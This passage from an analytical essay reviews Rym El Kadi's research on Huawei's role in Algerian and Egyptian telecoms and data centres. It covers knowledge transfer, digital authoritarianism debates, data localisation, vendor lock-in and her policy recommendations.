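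In 2018, Tugendhat did 41 interviews in Kenya and Nigeria, including with Huawei's rivals, resellers and customers, and with lecturers and government officials. The resulting working paper was somewhat more hopeful than El Kadi's research. One Nigerian telephone company had hired former Huawei employees to deal with problems in its Huawei equipment. Small firms that maintained networks as Huawei's subcontractors might also learn enough to win such contracts on their own. But after follow-up interviews, Tugendhat concluded in a 2021 article that Huawei offered no significant opportunities for knowledge transfer that could lead to upgrading. The reasons included obstacles within Kenya and Nigeria and limits on what Huawei would share.

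The choice of interviewees probably explains much of the disagreement. People trained by Huawei usually say they learned something useful, including those El Kadi interviewed. Her more critical findings come largely from subcontractors and customers, and from engineers who described what they held back. A study limited to Huawei's staff and trainees, like Agbebi's, would include fewer of the people who felt shut out. Differences between countries are a weaker explanation, because Tugendhat also worked in Nigeria.

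A wider range of interviewees brings other biases, since subcontractors, for example, want larger contracts. The studies also measure different things. Agbebi was mainly interested in whether people gained skills, while El Kadi asks whether local companies became more capable. An Algerian engineer may get a much better job because of Huawei's training, but if that job is at Ericsson or in France, Algerian companies gain little.

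## Does Chinese infrastructure spread Chinese control, and what does she advise?

El Kadi thinks North African governments, more than Beijing, decide how much to censor and monitor their citizens. She is more worried that these governments will depend on foreign companies to run the systems that hold their most important data. Most of her advice is about avoiding that dependence.

### The dispute over digital authoritarianism

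"Digital authoritarianism" means using digital technology to censor, monitor or manipulate a population. Several writers, mostly American, see the Digital Silk Road as a way for China to spread it. In her *Global Policy* article, El Kadi says Jonathan Hillman's 2021 book *The Digital Silk Road* portrays a single "China Inc." with a plan to conquer the global internet and transplant its own model abroad. Clayton Cheney argued in 2019 that China uses the programme to spread "political illiberalism", partly through disinformation. El Kadi says Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole also treat the programme as a geopolitical strategy that weakens democracy and American influence. She criticises all four writers, so her summaries may make them sound more alike than they are.

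Their best argument is that a supplier may be able to misuse a network whatever the host government wants. In 2018, *Le Monde* reported that confidential data from the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters in Addis Ababa had gone to Shanghai every night. According to El Kadi, this lasted from 2012 to 2017, and the African Union then bought its own servers and declined China's offer to configure them. Huawei had supplied servers and other systems for the building. But this is evidence of spying, not of persuading African governments to censor their own people. El Kadi adds that American intelligence agencies also collected foreigners' data through American technology companies.

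Iginio Gagliardone's 2019 book on China and the African internet compared two democracies, Kenya and Ghana, with two autocracies, Ethiopia and Rwanda. Gagliardone found that Chinese companies supported a more open or more closed internet depending on what each government wanted, which suggests that China was not exporting a single model. The comparison is persuasive because the suppliers were similar and the results differed. It is less reassuring about the long term, since a democracy that later turns authoritarian will still have the equipment.

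Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz also doubt that China deliberately exports a model, but they think its influence spreads anyway. They call this the "Beijing Effect" and describe three ways it works:

- Governments choose to copy China's rules because they want control over their data and rapid digital growth.
- Chinese companies help write international technical standards. Huawei has been a leader on 5G and has proposed a new internet protocol at the International Telecommunication Union.
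- Chinese companies build the infrastructure that the rules require. A government can't make its ministries keep their data at home until it has data centres to put it in.

This theory can explain why a country comes to resemble China without pressure from Beijing. In Pakistan, Erie and Streinz found no evidence that China had imposed its model. Strong demand for Chinese-built systems and weak local law had brought the two countries' approaches closer. But the first mechanism is hard to test, because an authoritarian government might have passed the same laws without China's example.

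El Kadi's position is close to both Gagliardone's and Erie and Streinz's. She agrees that host governments make the main choices, and builds her own research on data around the third mechanism. She also finds that China is not the only model. Algeria's 2018 data protection law and Egypt's 2020 law both borrow heavily from the European Union's privacy rules, because both countries want European trade and investment. Egypt exempts the presidency, the defence and interior ministries and the intelligence service. Algeria bans transfers of personal data abroad that might harm "public security" or "vital interests", but doesn't define either term.

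### Has her view changed?

El Kadi was more alarmed in her 2019 Chatham House comment, where she warned that China could shape the internet in ways that "normalize censorship and restrict freedoms" and might monitor North African data traffic. She also thought Chinese companies could use their control of data flows to identify and eliminate local competitors. In 2018, China had held sessions on censorship and surveillance for media officials from Morocco, Egypt and Libya. She wrote that repressive laws resembling China's had usually followed such sessions.

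Six years later, she gave host governments more of the responsibility. In *Local Visions*, an IEMed yearbook article, El Kadi (2025) argues that demand from governments in the region largely explains the spread of authoritarian digital practices. She notes that Chinese companies work with both democracies and dictatorships and adapt to each. In *Global Policy*, she still reports "an impulse to expand online surveillance" as Algeria and Egypt seek more control over their data. She also repeats her 2019 example of Egypt's 2018 cybercrime law and the hundreds of websites the government has blocked.

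Most of this is a change of emphasis. El Kadi already wrote in 2019 that semi-authoritarian governments found China's methods appealing, and she repeated the point in nearly the same words in 2025. In her 2022 Carnegie paper, she described Algeria and Egypt as having pressed Huawei for more local manufacturing and technology transfer.

She changed her mind on two points. Her 2019 comment suggested that Chinese training sessions led to repressive laws, though her only evidence was that the laws came after the sessions. Her thesis finds no evidence that China actively imposes its model, or that Huawei directly exploits the data of the two institutions she studied. But she still fears Chinese spying, and warns that Algerian and Egyptian security services may be exposing themselves to a larger Chinese surveillance operation.

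Her interviews, which began in 2021, probably influenced this change, but they can't show who is responsible for surveillance. Her categories of interviewee don't include police or intelligence officers, or the people they monitor, so her claim about government demand relies heavily on other researchers' work.

### Who controls the data in a Huawei-built data centre?

Many governments now practise data localisation, keeping data on servers inside the country where it was produced. By July 2023, about 36 African governments had put conditions on sending data abroad or required companies to store it locally. Most lack the data centres to hold it. In 2022, Africa had 84 data centres that rented space to several organisations, compared with 1,257 in Western Europe and 2,163 in North America. Chinese companies are helping to supply the missing data centres, and China is a leading advocate of localisation.

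In her thesis, El Kadi examines two Huawei-built data centres to see whether storing data at home gives a country control over it. One belongs to Sonatrach, Algeria's state oil and gas company. In the 1990s, Sonatrach kept most of its data on servers in Europe and the United States. It began to bring the data home in the early 2010s, and built five data centres for its ten main departments and 200 subsidiaries. But the centres worked separately, so an overloaded centre could not automatically pass data to another, and staff moved some data by hand in Excel spreadsheets.

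In the last years of Bouteflika's presidency, Sonatrach gave up its plan to develop the system itself and hired Huawei. Huawei proposed to combine the data centres in one cloud system and add software to manage the whole group. It would later install sensors and data analysis tools that used artificial intelligence (AI) in the oil fields. Huawei was still storing and processing Sonatrach's data in 2025.

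Egypt's National Research Centre, which has about 4,800 scientists, had a similar experience. Its emails and research had been scattered across servers around the world. In 2016 it installed its own equipment in 16 buildings on its Cairo campus, and 11 engineers travelled between them to keep everything running. The centre struggled to keep good engineers because multinationals paid more. In 2017 it signed an agreement with Huawei for a single data centre, with power, cooling, cabling and software in one package. Huawei promised that the new system would need less skilled staff. El Kadi sees that as a drawback, because local engineers learn less when the supplier does the difficult work.

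Both organisations own their data centres, and local law applies to the data inside. El Kadi argues that Huawei can still have a lot of control because it stays involved in running the systems. Several of Huawei's Egyptian engineers told her that the company had continuous access to the stored data. A new employee in Cairo said the job went beyond repairs: "I also access data from the servers, clean it up". The employee then looked for patterns and shared them with the clients.

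The software can also make it hard to change supplier. Huawei's platform determines how an organisation formats its data and how other programs can use it. Cloud companies often say their systems are compatible with OpenStack, a free, open-source platform, but add features of their own. A customer that switches may have to convert its data and rewrite its programs. Sonatrach could therefore own every server in its data centre and still find it too expensive to replace Huawei. Amazon, Microsoft and Google create similar lock-in, so buying from an American company would not solve the problem.

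These cases are better evidence of dependence than of foreign control. El Kadi concludes that control remains firmly with Huawei, but the National Research Centre kept some of its own technical staff. An engineer who can open a customer's data to maintain a system may still have no right to copy it or use it for anything else. El Kadi does not describe Huawei's contracts, the records of who has accessed the data or who holds the encryption keys, and what Huawei could do without permission depends on these.

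It is also hard to tell how much the two organisations would have learned by continuing alone. Their own systems seem to have worked badly, although some of the evidence comes from Huawei's publicity. El Kadi attributes the Egyptian deal partly to President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's 2015 visit to Beijing. She writes that the partnership followed within a few months, but dates the agreement to 2017. The research centre's IT manager gave simpler reasons, saying that Huawei's data centre was compact and cheaper than any other.

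Local companies have gained little from localisation. Certified data-centre builders in Egypt told El Kadi that unnecessarily high requirements exclude them from government contracts. Algerian cloud companies receive authorisations lasting seven years at most, and the regulator can withdraw them without explanation. One interviewee's account suggests it has often done so to make room for people connected to powerful generals. In March 2024, President Abdelmadjid Tebboune ordered officials to give Huawei the contract for another large state data centre. El Kadi reports that the government cited urgency as its reason for not holding an open tender.

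The Algerian and Egyptian states gain more control than China does. When data is stored within their borders, their courts and security services can reach it more easily, even if a foreign company runs the servers. El Kadi rejects the label "digital colonialism" because Sonatrach and the National Research Centre chose to bring Huawei in.

### What she advises, and what stands in the way

El Kadi has given governments broadly similar advice since 2019, when she urged them to fund and protect promising local companies and to include technology transfer and joint research in their agreements with China. She now also advises them to buy from several suppliers and to negotiate alongside their neighbours.

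Using several suppliers would make it easier to bargain over prices and reduce the damage if sanctions hit one of them. The obstacle is cost, because Huawei's and ZTE's equipment is 20 to 30 per cent cheaper than Ericsson's and Nokia's, according to El Kadi's IEMed article. At that discount, equipment that costs US$100 million from Huawei would cost between US$125 million and US$143 million from Ericsson or Nokia. Buying a third of the order from one of them instead would raise the total cost by about 8 to 14 per cent, before any extra cost of making the two systems work together.

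A government might accept that cost to gain bargaining power, but it would also have to finance the Western share without a Chinese loan. In her Oxford interview, *Collective bargaining would help maximise gains from negotiations with leading tech firms* (Global Economic Governance Programme), she said African countries would probably choose Huawei for 5G too, because staying with one supplier is cheaper. Algeria's fibre contract has two suppliers, but both are Chinese, so having two gives little protection if relations with Beijing deteriorate or American sanctions hit both companies.

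El Kadi suggests that governments could support local firms by requiring foreign and local companies to bid for large projects together, with a clear division of work and agreed terms for sharing technology. They could also help local employers match multinationals' salaries, so that experienced engineers and managers join local firms. Universities, she argues, should teach skills that work with any company's equipment. She recommends Brazil's industrial training service, SENAI, as a model because it designs its courses with employers and can adapt them quickly.

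Joint bids would directly address the exclusion that local companies described to El Kadi, and a government could start with a few contracts. Building a domestic industry is harder in a small market. In 2024, India's central bank planned a cloud service for financial institutions and invited only local technology companies to bid. India has enough potential customers to support such companies, and China's huge home market helped Huawei in the same way. She acknowledges that most developing countries can't copy this.

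Politics may be as much of an obstacle as size. In Algeria, the same officials who withdraw authorisations from unfavoured cloud companies could direct subsidies to favoured ones. The government announced in 2022 that it would help pay for local data-centre companies' international certification, but had not done so when El Kadi was writing. Her proposals need a fairly capable and impartial state, and her research gives reasons to doubt that Algeria has one.

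Because North African markets are small, El Kadi advises the region's countries to negotiate together and adopt common rules on data. They could then offer suppliers a larger market and demand more in return. At the continental level, she points to the African Continental Free Trade Area and a planned single digital market, due by 2030.

But she told the Global Economic Governance Programme that North African governments mostly compete for investment, sometimes in a "race to the bottom". Algeria and Morocco are rivals over Western Sahara and over Morocco's normalisation of relations with Israel. Tebboune has since called for a common African strategy, including shared data capacity and fibre-optic links, at a 2026 technology summit in Algiers. APA News' *Algeria leads push for continental digital independence* noted a persistent gap between such rhetoric and the state of the continent's technology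 sector. A common North African purchasing policy looks unlikely while the region's largest countries negotiate separately, though smaller steps such as common data rules may be possible.

El Kadi thinks competition between China and the West can help even a country that negotiates alone. With several lenders to choose from, it could ask for lower interest rates or more training. But she gives no example of Algeria or Egypt using a Western offer to get better terms from China. The closest example is Huawei's phone factory in Algiers, though Algeria's leverage there was its ban on phone imports, which made Huawei fear losing market share.

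She advises Western governments to offer what developing countries need instead of focusing on countering China. Her main example of what to avoid is the Clean Network, a programme from Donald Trump's first presidency. She says it offered loans to replace Chinese equipment with more expensive American equipment. Egyptian policymakers told her they found this insulting, given how much infrastructure their country still lacked.

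The advice is sensible, but understanding local needs better will not make Western projects affordable. In Kenya, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 backed a US$1 billion data centre that would have given the country an alternative to Chinese suppliers. Akwagyiram (2026), in *China's Digital Silk Road tightens grip on Africa*, reports that President William Ruto has confirmed the project will not go ahead, and sees this as a sign of the financial and electoral pressures on non-Chinese investors. A Western government that followed El Kadi's advice would probably also have to subsidise its companies' projects.

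### AI and her newer work at Oxford

AI is a minor subject in El Kadi's published work. She usually mentions it as one of the things Chinese companies sell or teach. Her examples in her IEMed article include Huawei's cloud and AI platform for the Egyptian government and SenseTime's plan for a regional research headquarters in the United Arab Emirates. In her thesis, she argues that AI makes control over data more valuable, because the companies and countries with the most data may gain the most from AI.

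She was more hopeful in the thesis's conclusion, which she wrote in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model built with fewer chips than its competitors used. Because DeepSeek had made its code public, she thought companies in poorer countries might adapt such models to local needs. She presented this as a subject for future research. Free models could make AI products cheaper to develop, but companies would still need data centres to run them, so the dependence she describes could continue.

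Her newer work at Oxford is about industrial policy more generally. In *Development Rethought or Forgotten?*, Albertone, El Kadi and Lebdioui (2025) reviewed the 2024 *Trade and Development Report* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. UNCTAD (2024) called for a fundamental rethink of development because slow growth, high debt, weak investment and divided global trade were widening the gap between industrialised and developing countries. It saw new opportunities in trade between developing countries and in demand for critical minerals.

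ODID also lists *Attracting Quality FDI in Mexico: Institutions, Linkages, and the Path to Industrial Upgrading*, a TIDE working paper on foreign direct investment. The subtitle suggests that she is now studying how ties between foreign and local companies affect upgrading in Mexico, as she did in North Africa. The list gives no date or co-authors for the paper and includes no publication dated 2026.
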